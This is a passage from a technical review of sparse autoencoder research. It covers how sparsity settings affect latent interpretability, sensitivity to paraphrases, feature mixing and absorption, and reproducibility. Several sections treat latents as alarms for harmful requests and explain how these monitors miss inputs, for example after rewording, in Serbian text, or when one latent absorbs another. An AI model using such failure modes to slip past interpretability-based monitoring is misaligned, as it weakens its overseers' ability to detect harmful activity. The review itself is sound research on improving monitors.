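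The weak correlation between sparsity and automated interpretability doesn't capture that the sparsest SAEs scored highest and those with intermediate sparsity scored lowest. The 27 results cover only three levels of sparsity, one for each kind of SAE. SAEs with an L1 penalty had about 50% of their latents active on each patch and an average automated interpretability score of 0.26. TopK SAEs had 20% active and averaged 0.08. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to explain whatever is left over, had 0.8% active and averaged 0.35.

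This result is hard to attribute to sparsity alone because the three kinds of SAE also differ in how they select which latents are active. The two denser kinds are also unusual. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, so with 20% active, they used over 2,400 at once to reconstruct activations with at most 768 dimensions. That puts little pressure on the SAE to separate features from each other.

Differences in reported monosemanticity scores may come more from the formula than from the latents. Pach and colleagues describe the score as a weighted average, but the formula they print divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent that fires on 10% of images would score at most about 0.01, because only about 1% of pairs have both images activating it. Yet some of their latents score 1.00, so they presumably divided by the total weight in practice. Chiaburu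 and colleagues give the formula without dividing by the total weight, and their averages run from 0.0004 to 0.106.

If they computed the scores that way, sparse latents were at a disadvantage. The results fit this explanation. For every pairing of image model and dataset, the densest SAE had the highest monosemanticity score and the sparsest had the lowest. The image model's raw activations, which are denser still, scored higher than SAE latents on monosemanticity but lower on automated interpretability at all four layers tested.

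The automated score is also limited to the 200 latents with the highest average activity in each dictionary, which leaves out most of the rare ones. To check the score against people, the researchers asked 16 participants to explain two latents, one for branches and one for water, and then predict their activity on new images. Across 14 images, the language model's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is some evidence that the model and people do worse on the same images. But the test used only two latents, both from the sparsest kind of SAE, so we can't tell from it whether people would rank latents or dictionaries in the same order as the automated score.

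### Why do the findings differ?

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| Study | What it compared | Sparsity measure | Interpretability test | Score of sparser units or codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Units within a model | Share of positions or images without positive activity | People choose between two images | No clear difference |
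| Dreyer and colleagues | Latents within an SAE | Firing frequency | Similarity of the top 20 images | Lower |
| Pach and colleagues | SAEs | Active latents per image | Weighted similarity of image pairs | Higher |
| Balagansky and colleagues | SAEs | L0 | Detection from explanations | Higher for TopK and BatchTopK, about the same for hierarchical |
| Renzulli and colleagues | SAEs | L0 | Concentration on one medical label | Higher, then lower |
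| Chiaburu and colleagues | Three kinds of SAE | Share of latents active | Prediction from captions | Highest for the sparsest, lowest for the middle |

Some results that seem to conflict could all be true, because comparing latents within a dictionary is different from comparing dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary with an L0 of 32 has equal numbers of two kinds of latent. One kind fires on 0.01% of tokens and has an average interpretability score of 0.75, and the other fires on 0.1% and scores 0.85. In a second dictionary with an L0 of 128, the two kinds fire four times as often and score 0.65 and 0.75. Frequent latents score higher within each dictionary, but the sparser dictionary has the higher average, at 0.80 against 0.70. An operator should then choose the sparser dictionary and avoid its rarest latents.

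The result also depends on the range of sparsity a study covers. If interpretability first rises and then falls as codes get sparser, as in the X-ray study, a comparison of fairly dense codes would find the sparser ones easier to interpret, while a comparison of very sparse codes would find them harder. A study that covered both sides of the peak could find no correlation. Colin and colleagues narrowed the range beforehand by leaving out latents that were active on more than 10% of image patches, so their scores can't show whether people find those latents harder to understand.

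All of these studies measure sparsity by counting active values. None uses kurtosis, the Treves–Rolls ratio, Hoyer sparseness or the Gini index to compare interpretability. The choice of measure could matter a great deal for the CLIP latents, where the strength of the top activations predicted clarity much better than firing frequency did. A latent like unit B, which is dense by firing frequency but sparse by kurtosis, might well have high clarity because of its few strong activations. Sparser latents could then seem harder to interpret when sparsity is measured by firing frequency, but easier when it is measured by kurtosis.

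## Does L0 predict whether features fire when they should?

Interpretability scores are little help in judging how often a latent fails to fire when it should. Two studies have tested for these misses directly in SAEs with different numbers of active latents (L0), but their results seem to conflict. Tian and colleagues found that latents fired slightly more reliably in SAEs with a higher L0. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE made some latents much less reliable.

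### Testing a latent on new text

Both studies measure sensitivity, the stand-in for recall that doesn't require labels. Tian and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. **Collect activating text.** They run the model on 2 million tokens and cut out 15 short passages that activate the latent. Ten are those with the highest activations, and the other five are sampled in proportion to activation. Each passage includes the ten tokens before the activating token and the ten after it.
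2. **Generate similar text.** GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, reads the 15 passages with the activating tokens marked and writes ten new ones that should also activate the latent.
3. **Count firings.** The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.
4. **Check with people.** Annotators judge whether the new texts really resemble the originals.

The last step matters because unsuitable text from the language model could by itself give a latent a low score. Annotators compared 102 texts with real activating examples without knowing where each text came from. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the latent. The annotators rated 79% of these 62 as indistinguishable from the real examples and only one as unrelated. When the text was another real activating example, they rated 83% as indistinguishable. So in most of the failures, the latent seems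 to have missed text it should have fired on, at least for the highly interpretable latents used in this check.

Some failures may occur because the token meant to activate the latent appears early in the generated text. In about 30% of the texts, at most five tokens came before it, and these texts failed more often. Eight latents had a sensitivity of zero despite interpretability scores above 0.9, and Tian and colleagues think early placement might explain three of them.

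### Do rarer latents miss more?

The main test used an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, with about a million latents and an average L0 of 107. Of 10,000 sampled latents, it included the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens and were still activated by at least 90% of their shortened passages.

Most of these latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. If an operator used these latents as alarms, about 1 in 16 would miss at least half of the texts it should catch.

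Firing frequency would hardly help to avoid these latents, since its correlation with sensitivity was only −0.06. Interpretability had a somewhat stronger correlation, at 0.24. Each sensitivity score comes from only ten texts, which weakens both correlations. For a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.9, the score has a standard error of about 0.09. That is probably too small to hide a strong relationship with frequency, because the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

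Tian and colleagues then compared 29 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0, and therefore less sparse codes, had higher sensitivity. The paper describes this as sensitivity increasing with sparsity because it uses "sparsity" to mean L0.

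L0 had a small effect on average sensitivity. As L0 ranged from about 20 to 200, sensitivity varied by about 2 percentage points at each of these two widths, compared with about 7 points between them. Both trends remained after the latents were reweighted so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies. They also appeared in a smaller test of seven kinds of SAE on two models, although the L0 trend was noisier there.

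Raising L0 can make latents fire when they shouldn't, which sensitivity doesn't measure. On artificial data with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 15 to 45 and found that recall went up but precision went down. When more latents fire, they pick up more weak cases of each feature, but also more interference from other features. A higher L0 could therefore give an operator fewer misses but more false alarms.

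The averages for wide SAEs also leave out most of their latents. The shortened-passage filter excluded 51% of the latents tested in the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% in the million-latent ones. The excluded latents had fired often enough to supply 15 passages each, but many presumably needed more context than the shortened passages contained. Tian and colleagues found the same trends with other cutoffs for this filter, but the scores still describe mostly simple latents that respond to nearby words.

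*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of only 10 to 20 on Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, using 300 sentences and paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Latents whose labels described the content of a sentence missed 14.8% of its English paraphrases at layer 16 and 7.3% at layer 53, for sensitivities of about 0.85 and 0.93. So an SAE with a very low L0 can still contain fairly reliable latents. But Karne tested only latents that had already fired on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, so ordinary latents would probably miss more.

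The same latents missed many more sentences in Serbian. At layer 53, they missed 25.6% of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. An operator who tested an alarm only on English paraphrases would greatly overestimate how well it works in Serbian.

### What happens when more latents can be active?

Huang and colleagues studied TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase ordinary texts, and people checked that the meaning hadn't changed. They measured sensitivity as the share of cases in which a latent active on the original was also active on the paraphrase.

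Rare latents are defined here as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, medium latents on 5% to 50%, and common latents on more than 50%. The experiment used SAEs trained with every combination of three widths and three active budgets, with three random starts for each combination. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents at each budget and width.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
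|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (k) | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Average sensitivity at that budget | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary width | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Average sensitivity at that width | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising the budget from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 points, while width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with the error at the largest width falling from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who chose the budget with the best reconstruction would therefore, on average, get the least reliable rare latents.

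But the averages may hide an important exception. Huang and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 0.585 for the SAE with 12,288 latents and a budget of 128, based on five random starts. The average over all three budgets at that width is 0.570, so the other two must average

$$\frac{3\times0.570-0.585}{2}\approx0.56$$

If the runs are comparable, a budget of 128 was no worse than the smaller budgets in the widest dictionary. Most of the decline would then come from the narrower dictionaries, where 128 latents are a larger share of the total. The nine separate results would show whether this is true, but the paper reports only the averages.

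The decline was also just as large for medium-frequency latents as for rare ones, although Huang and colleagues describe it as selective for rare latents. In an SAE with 3,072 latents and a budget of 32, sensitivity was 0.650 for rare latents and 0.683 for medium ones. In one with 12,288 latents and a budget of 128, it was 0.585 and 0.617. Common latents stayed above 0.95, but this is less impressive than it looks because a latent that fires on most inputs will often fire on a paraphrase by chance.

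Even the "rare" latents fire often by the standards of most SAEs. In the SAE with 12,288 latents and a budget of 128, 11,892 latents fired at least once, but 8,758 of these (74%) fired on less than 0.5% of tokens, too few to be in any of the three groups. Raising the budget also changes which latents belong to the rare group. At this width, the maximum average firing frequency is 0.26% with a budget of 32 and 1.04% with a budget of 128. Some of the decline could therefore come from comparing different kinds of latent.

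### Why does a small change silence a latent?

A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ highest scores and sets any negative ones among them to zero. Huang and colleagues note that the $k$th highest score is often negative when $k$ is large, so the actual L0 can be lower than $k$.

Suppose that only the three highest-scoring latents are active on each text, and that the four highest scores on one text are 5.00, 3.00, 1.02 and 1.00. If a paraphrase lowers the third score to 1.01 and raises the fourth to 1.03, the third latent becomes inactive even though its score has barely changed. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, all four latents would be active on both texts.

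The active margin measures how close a latent is to this fate. If latent $i$ has the score $a_i$ and the cutoff is $c$, its margin is

$$m_i = a_i - c$$

A paraphrase can change both the latent's score and the cutoff. If it changes the margin by $\eta_i$, the latent leaves the active set when $m_i + \eta_i < 0$, so

$$P(\text{dropout}) = P(\eta_i < -m_i)$$

If paraphrasing shifts most margins by similar amounts, latents with small margins should drop out most often.

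Huang and colleagues measured how well the margin predicts dropouts using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen dropout had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen latent that stayed active. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8, based on one training run, and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers.

The paper also sorts latents into eight groups by margin. Dropout rates fall from 94.1% in the group nearest the cutoff to 0.6% in the farthest. These rates imply an AUROC of about 0.90, well above the 0.728 reported for the same layer, so the two results probably don't cover the same activations. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include latents that made the top 128 with negative scores and were never active. The reported 0.728 is the safer guide to how well the margin works.

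However, the margin may add little information beyond activation strength. All latents on one input have the same cutoff, so ranking them by margin or by score gives the same order. Huang and colleagues don't compare the two as predictors. The result may mostly mean that strong activations are more likely than weak ones to persist when the input is reworded.

That would also explain why the pattern extends beyond TopK. In a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 9B, about 24% of activations disappeared after paraphrasing, including 61.8% of those nearest their latent's threshold but only 1.5% of those farthest from it. This test used only one SAE, so it doesn't show how L0 affects JumpReLU latents.

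Latents can also switch off when a change adds meaning. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, although a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Some losses are unavoidable in a TopK SAE with a full budget, because a new latent can become active only by replacing another. But losses were also large in SAEs without a fixed budget. Many of the lost latents had scores near zero rather than strongly negative ones, which suggests that they had narrowly missed being active.

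### Is a crowded cutoff the problem?

Besides the margin of each latent, Huang and colleagues measured how close the scores on either side of the cutoff were for each text. They called a text near-cutoff if the $k$th and $(k+1)$th highest scores were less than 0.01 apart. The share of near-cutoff texts was 10% at a budget of 32, 27% at 64, and 54% at 128.

Part of this increase is simple arithmetic, because scores tend to be closer together further down a ranking. If the scores had an exponential distribution with mean $s$, the gap after the $k$th highest would average $s/k$, and the chance of a gap below 0.01 would be

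$$1-e^{-0.01k/s}$$

If we choose $s$ so that the near-cutoff share is 10% at a budget of 32, the share is 34% at a budget of 128. So it would more than triple even if nothing about the latents had changed.

Reducing crowding near the cutoff also didn't make latents more reliable. When Huang and colleagues trained an SAE to widen the gap on every text, the near-cutoff share fell from 54.0% to 26.8%, but the sensitivity of rare latents dropped from 0.585 to 0.428. Reconstruction error quadrupled, and the share of latents that ever fired fell from 97% to 73%.

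Their more successful method, pairwise rank stabilization, focuses on the order of the scores. During training, it takes a text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$. For each latent $i$ that is active on $x$, it adds the penalty

$$\lambda\max\left(0,\ \gamma-\left[a_i(x')-B(x')\right]\right)$$

Here $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the highest scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The penalty is zero if the latent's score exceeds this average by at least $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to reconstruction error. The final version averaged eight of these scores and used a $\gamma$ of 0.01.

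On the texts used to choose these settings, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.585 to 0.707. On 856 other texts, it rose from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction hardly changed, and the near-cutoff share stayed at about 54%, which is further evidence that this share doesn't determine sensitivity. The baseline scores of 0.585 and 0.467 come from the same SAEs, so the 12-point difference between them is due only to the choice of test texts.

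The method worked less well on two other models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Model | Width | Active budget | Near-cutoff texts | Sensitivity of rare latents | After stabilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 32 | 10.3% | 0.650 | not tested |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 128 | 54.0% | 0.585 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6,144 | 32 | 17.8% | 0.987 | not tested |
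| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24,576 | 128 | 74.4% | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 64 | 18.5% | 0.672 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65,536 | 64 | 18.6% | 0.647 | 0.639 |

The gain was 1.7 points on Qwen, where there was little room for improvement, and the small drop on Gemma was within the noise. The table also shows that near-cutoff shares are a poor way to compare models. The wider Qwen SAE has the largest near-cutoff share, but its rare latents are far more reliable than those of GPT-2 or Gemma.

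A more serious problem for monitoring is that stabilization also made latents fire more often on the wrong texts. In a separate test on GPT-2, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507. The difference between the two barely changed, from 0.238 to 0.248. Huang and colleagues say that false positives on unrelated text stayed low in another check, but they don't give the figures. An operator would want to see them, since a latent can gain sensitivity just by firing more often.

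### Why do the two studies disagree about L0?

The studies differ in several ways that could each affect the result, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Difference | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Has anyone tested whether it matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the SAE selects latents | Mainly JumpReLU, with a smaller test of seven kinds | TopK | Partly |
| Firing frequency | At least 15 passages in 2 million tokens | 0.5% to 5% of tokens | Partly |
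| Latents left out | 51% to 79% failed the shortened-passage filter | 74% of those that ever fired were too rare | Partly |
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M | Mainly GPT-2 small | Not for L0 alone |
| Test text | New texts based mostly on the strongest examples | Paraphrases of ordinary texts | No |
| What the SAE reads | Individual tokens | An average over the whole text | No |

The selection method is an obvious possible explanation, because only TopK makes latents compete for a fixed number of places on each input. But it is less likely to be the whole explanation, because sensitivity still tended to rise with L0 in the smaller test by Tian and colleagues, which included TopK SAEs. Those results were too noisy to rule out an exception for TopK. The synthetic experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso doesn't test this explanation, because it included BatchTopK but not ordinary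 TopK.

Firing frequency is another possible explanation. The average latent in the million-latent SAE fires on about 0.01% of tokens, so the "rare" latents in the GPT-2 study fire about 50 to 500 times as often. Reweighting by frequency didn't change the trend that Tian and colleagues found, but it could only adjust for frequencies present in their data. Changing the cutoff for their shortened-passage filter also doesn't show how the excluded latents would behave in a test with longer passages.

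The language model could matter too, but the tests on other models don't isolate the budget's effect. On Qwen, Huang and colleagues increased the dictionary width and the budget together. On Gemma, they increased only the width, and sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647. This drop agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that wider dictionaries have less sensitive latents, but not with the GPT-2 result that width hardly matters.

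The choice of test text could produce opposite trends even if the latents behaved identically. Imagine a latent that scores 5 on some texts and 1.5 on three times as many others. Rewriting a text changes the score by a random amount, anywhere from −4 to +2 with equal probability. If the threshold is 3, only the strong texts activate the latent, and it fires on 67% of their rewrites. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises L0, and the latent now fires on every rewrite of a strong text. But the weak texts also activate it now, and it fires on only 42% of their rewrites. Its average over all activating texts is therefore

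$$\frac{1\times1.00+3\times0.42}{4}\approx0.56$$

Sensitivity would rise from 0.67 to 1 in a test based on the strongest examples, but fall to 0.56 in a test based on every activation. Tian and colleagues take 10 of their 15 examples from the highest activations, while Huang and colleagues count every activation. This difference could explain much of the conflict, but nobody has run both tests on the same SAEs.

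Averaging could matter just as much. Huang and colleagues train their SAEs on individual tokens but measure sensitivity on the average activation over a whole text. A latent's score is linear before the cutoff, so its score on the average activation equals the average of its scores on the tokens. If it scores 8 on one token and −1 on the other 19, its average is

$$\frac{8-19}{20}=-0.55$$

The latent would clearly fire on that one token, but it does not fire on the averaged text. An operator who took the highest value over all the tokens would get an alarm, but this test records the latent as not firing.

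Latents that fire on averaged texts may be unusually unspecific. The "rare" latents in the GPT-2 study fire on at most 5% of tokens, yet those active on one text were also active on 45% of unrelated paraphrases. How often they fire on tokens evidently doesn't show how often they fire on averaged texts, so the drop from 0.645 to 0.497 may not apply to an alarm that checks tokens one at a time.

Paraphrases can also remove what a latent detects. One source text says that a band "transcends language", and its paraphrase says that the band "surpasses language barriers". A latent for the word "transcends" should fire only on the first, but the test would count the second as a miss. Tian and colleagues' method handles this case better because the language model is given the tokens that activated the latent and can keep the word in every new text.

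A wrong label can also make a latent appear to miss. Karne inspected 60 cases in which a latent had missed a Serbian sentence and found that the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of them. In the rest, the latent must have been responding to something else in the English and Russian versions. An operator who sees a miss therefore needs to check whether the latent failed or its label was wrong.

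### What can the margin add to L0?

Average L0 can't distinguish the original GPT-2 SAE from the stabilized one. Both have an active budget of 128, similar reconstruction error and almost the same number of latents that ever fire. Yet the sensitivity of their rare latents differs by 12 points on one set of texts and 9 on another. L0 also can't show which latents within an SAE are unreliable, because it is a single figure for the whole dictionary.

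The margin can be computed for every activation without labels or paraphrases. In one of the SAEs that Karne used, the typical active latent scored 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of their threshold. An operator could compute the same figures for a single latent. If most of its activations barely passed the threshold, small changes in wording would probably often stop it from firing. A latent with the same firing frequency but larger margins would be a safer choice, if both detect the right property.

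The SAE sets a latent's score to zero whether it falls just below the cutoff on a harmful request or the latent doesn't respond at all. By reading the scores before that step, an operator could set a lower threshold for one important latent without raising L0 for the whole dictionary. This might recover some of the near misses that Bolik and colleagues found, but it would also pick up weak responses to harmless text. Choosing the threshold would require labelled examples of harmful requests and harmless text.

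## Can a dictionary be too sparse to find the right features?

L0 affects both how reliably latents fire and which directions training finds for them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a right value, roughly the number of features that are actually active on an average input. Developers usually treat it instead as a free choice between a sparser code and better reconstruction. When L0 is above or below the right value, latents start to mix features, and an alarm built on a mixed latent responds partly to features it wasn't meant to detect.

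### How a low L0 mixes features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers built artificial activations from known ones. Their smallest example has five features whose directions are at right angles to each other. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

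An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly, but one with an L0 of 1.8 didn't, even though its training started from the correct solution. (BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because its budget covers a whole batch.) In the second SAE, the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature's direction. This component was negative when the correlation was −0.4.

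Negative mixing could be common in language models because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature. If the encoder had the same mixture, a French poem about Harry Potter would get a lower score and might not set off the alarm.

Mixing happens because it reduces reconstruction error, as the paper's example with two features shows. The features have perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and each has a strength of 1 when active. Only the first is active on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE can use only one latent per input.

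Suppose that one latent points exactly along $f_1$. It reconstructs the first kind of input perfectly but misses $f_2$ when both features are active, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error is therefore 0.4. Now tilt the latent towards $f_2$, so that its direction is

$$\frac{0.6f_1+0.4f_2}{\sqrt{0.52}}$$

The error on each input is its squared length minus its squared projection onto this direction:

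$$\text{first feature alone: } 1-\frac{0.6^2}{0.52}\approx0.308 \qquad \text{both: } 2-\frac{(0.6+0.4)^2}{0.52}\approx0.077$$

The average error is now $0.4\times0.308+0.4\times0.077\approx0.154$, less than half of what it was. Training therefore favours the mixed latent over the correct one.

A larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11 gave the same result. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

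In this example, an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent, while an L0 of 18 produced some mixed latents but left many others correct. Mistakes on the low side were also harder to undo. The SAE learned the true features when L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when it rose from 2 to 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more active features than the budget allows. The proof covers TopK SAEs without bias terms and always predicts positive mixing. But in their experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The bias terms of ordinary SAEs could explain the difference. A bias can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction, so mixing that feature into a latent reduces the error only if the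 feature is unusually common or rare when the latent fires.

### Estimating the right L0

Mixing makes latents more similar to each other. If two latents for unrelated features each contain a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose finding the right L0 from the average similarity between all pairs of decoder directions $w_1,\dots,w_h$:

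$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(w_i,w_j)\rvert$$

In the example with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. A test on language models used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. It compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on sparse probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a labelled property from a few latents. Across more than 100 tasks, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models. As L0 fell, $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise sharply at about the same point.

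The match was looser than in the artificial data. At one layer of Gemma, the lowest point of $c_{\text{dec}}$ lay in a long, flat stretch, so they looked for the bend in the curve instead. They consider the measure better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. It also averages over about 537 million pairs of latents, so an operator can't use it to tell whether a particular latent is mixed.

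A single L0 may not be best for every latent in a dictionary. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed less mixed than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs handled a high L0 better, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, whereas they estimated the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to be 200 to 250. The warning is reasonable, but it extends results from a few layers of two small models to many others. The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. For an SAE with room for only 25 of the 50 artificial features, it was 7.6 instead of 11. A survey that pools different models and dictionary sizes can't show how many SAEs are too sparse.

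### Why does sparsity reward absorption?

In the example with two features, the second feature never occurs without the first, just as every golden retriever is a dog. The calculation kept the second latent fixed along $f_2$. If that latent can move too, the SAE can reach zero error with only one active latent at a time, by pointing the first latent along $f_1$ and the second along $f_1+f_2$. The first latent then fires on dogs of other breeds. On a golden retriever, the second latent scores $\sqrt{2}$ and the first scores 1, so only the second fires, and it reconstructs the input perfectly.

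But the "dog" latent now fires on only half the dogs. This is called feature absorption, and it can also stop a latent for words starting with S from firing on "short".

Sparsity penalties favor absorption even without a fixed budget. Separate latents for "dog" and "golden retriever" would both be active on a golden retriever, at a value of 1 each. The combined latent reconstructs the same input equally well with a single value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which reduces L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. The training loss does not penalize the "dog" latent for being inactive on this input.

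Absorption can greatly reduce recall while leaving precision perfect. Suppose 5% of conversations are harmful, and 40% of those are requests for malware. If a malware latent absorbs the harmful direction, a general latent for harmful requests will fire on only 3% of conversations, and its recall will drop from 1 to 0.6. It will also look sparser when measured by firing frequency. An operator could restore the lost recall by raising the alarm when either latent fires, but would first have to discover that the malware latent exists.

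### Tests with known answers

The artificial data in SynthSAEBench includes the kind of hierarchy that leads to absorption. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a "child" feature can be active only when its "parent" is. The features also overlap and are correlated, and on average about 34 are active per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on this data, each with 4,096 latents, and compared every latent with its closest feature.

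Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so no setting did well on both, and no SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88. The best scores came from Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries to encourage general features to get their own latents. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but detected features poorly. The activations contained enough information to do better, since linear classifiers trained on labelled activations had an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features.

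Even an F1 of 0.88 overstates how well the dictionary recovers the features, because the score is averaged over latents rather than features. With 4,096 latents, at least three-quarters of the features have no latent of their own, and these features don't lower the score.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) looked for the latent closest to each true feature. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

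| Kind of SAE | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

The three unsuccessful kinds of SAE still explained about 67% of the variance when features were equally common and 71% when frequencies varied. So an SAE can have the right L0 and fairly good reconstruction but miss almost all of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

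When frequencies varied, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. This is a problem for an operator who wants to detect something rare. But this data had 32 features per dimension, while the data in *Sparse but Wrong* had one for every two dimensions. The right L0 might be enough to find the right features in one case and not in the other, and it isn't clear which case is closer to a real language model.

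Images that people have already labelled also provide known answers. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. They trained TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents on the image model CLIP, using budgets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. For each label, they looked for the latent, or combination of up to three latents, that detected it with the highest F1, then subtracted an untrained SAE's score.

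On the bird images, the match was best with a budget of 16 or 32 and declined sharply above that. On the everyday scenes, it was stable up to 32 and then declined. The budget doesn't need to equal the number of concepts in an image to work well. A budget of 32 equals the average number of labelled attributes in a bird image, but it also worked well on the everyday scenes, few of which contain anywhere near 32 of the 80 kinds of object.

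Combinations of latents consistently beat single latents, and a rough calculation shows one reason. With a budget of 32, the average latent fires on 32/1,024, or 3.1%, of images, while the average bird attribute is present in 32/312, or about 10%. Even with no false positives, a latent that fires this rarely could have a recall of at most about 0.3 for such an attribute.

Klotz and colleagues also edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast. They checked whether the matching latents switched on when an attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. For everyday scenes, the latents responded best with a budget of 32. For birds, smaller budgets worked best, and scores in one version of the test peaked at 16. Both tests suggest that a budget can be too high. The evidence that it can be too low is weaker, because some scores hardly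 changed or even improved at the smallest budgets.

### Do separate training runs agree?

L0 also affects recovery, the chance that a feature appears again after retraining. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this at three L0 values. For each value, they trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 latents and a different random initialization. They called a latent stable if both of the other SAEs recovered it, again with a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7.

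| Active budget (k) | Latents that fired at least 100 times | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Sparser codes were more reproducible. Lim and colleagues report that Paulo and Belrose found the same trend, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Latents that rarely or never fired explain part of the collapse at 256, but only about 16% of the others were stable.

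This can be consistent with the advice to use an L0 of around 200, because the models differ greatly in size. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so a budget of 256 allows half as many active latents as dimensions. With that many active latents, many different dictionaries could reconstruct the activations well. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so an L0 of 200 is only about 9% of its dimensions. The same share in Pythia-70M would be an L0 of about 44, which is below the smallest budget in the table.

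Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the latents are correct. If a low L0 makes a mixed latent the best way to reduce error, several runs could learn the same mixture. So the higher stability at low budgets is compatible with the argument in *Sparse but Wrong*.

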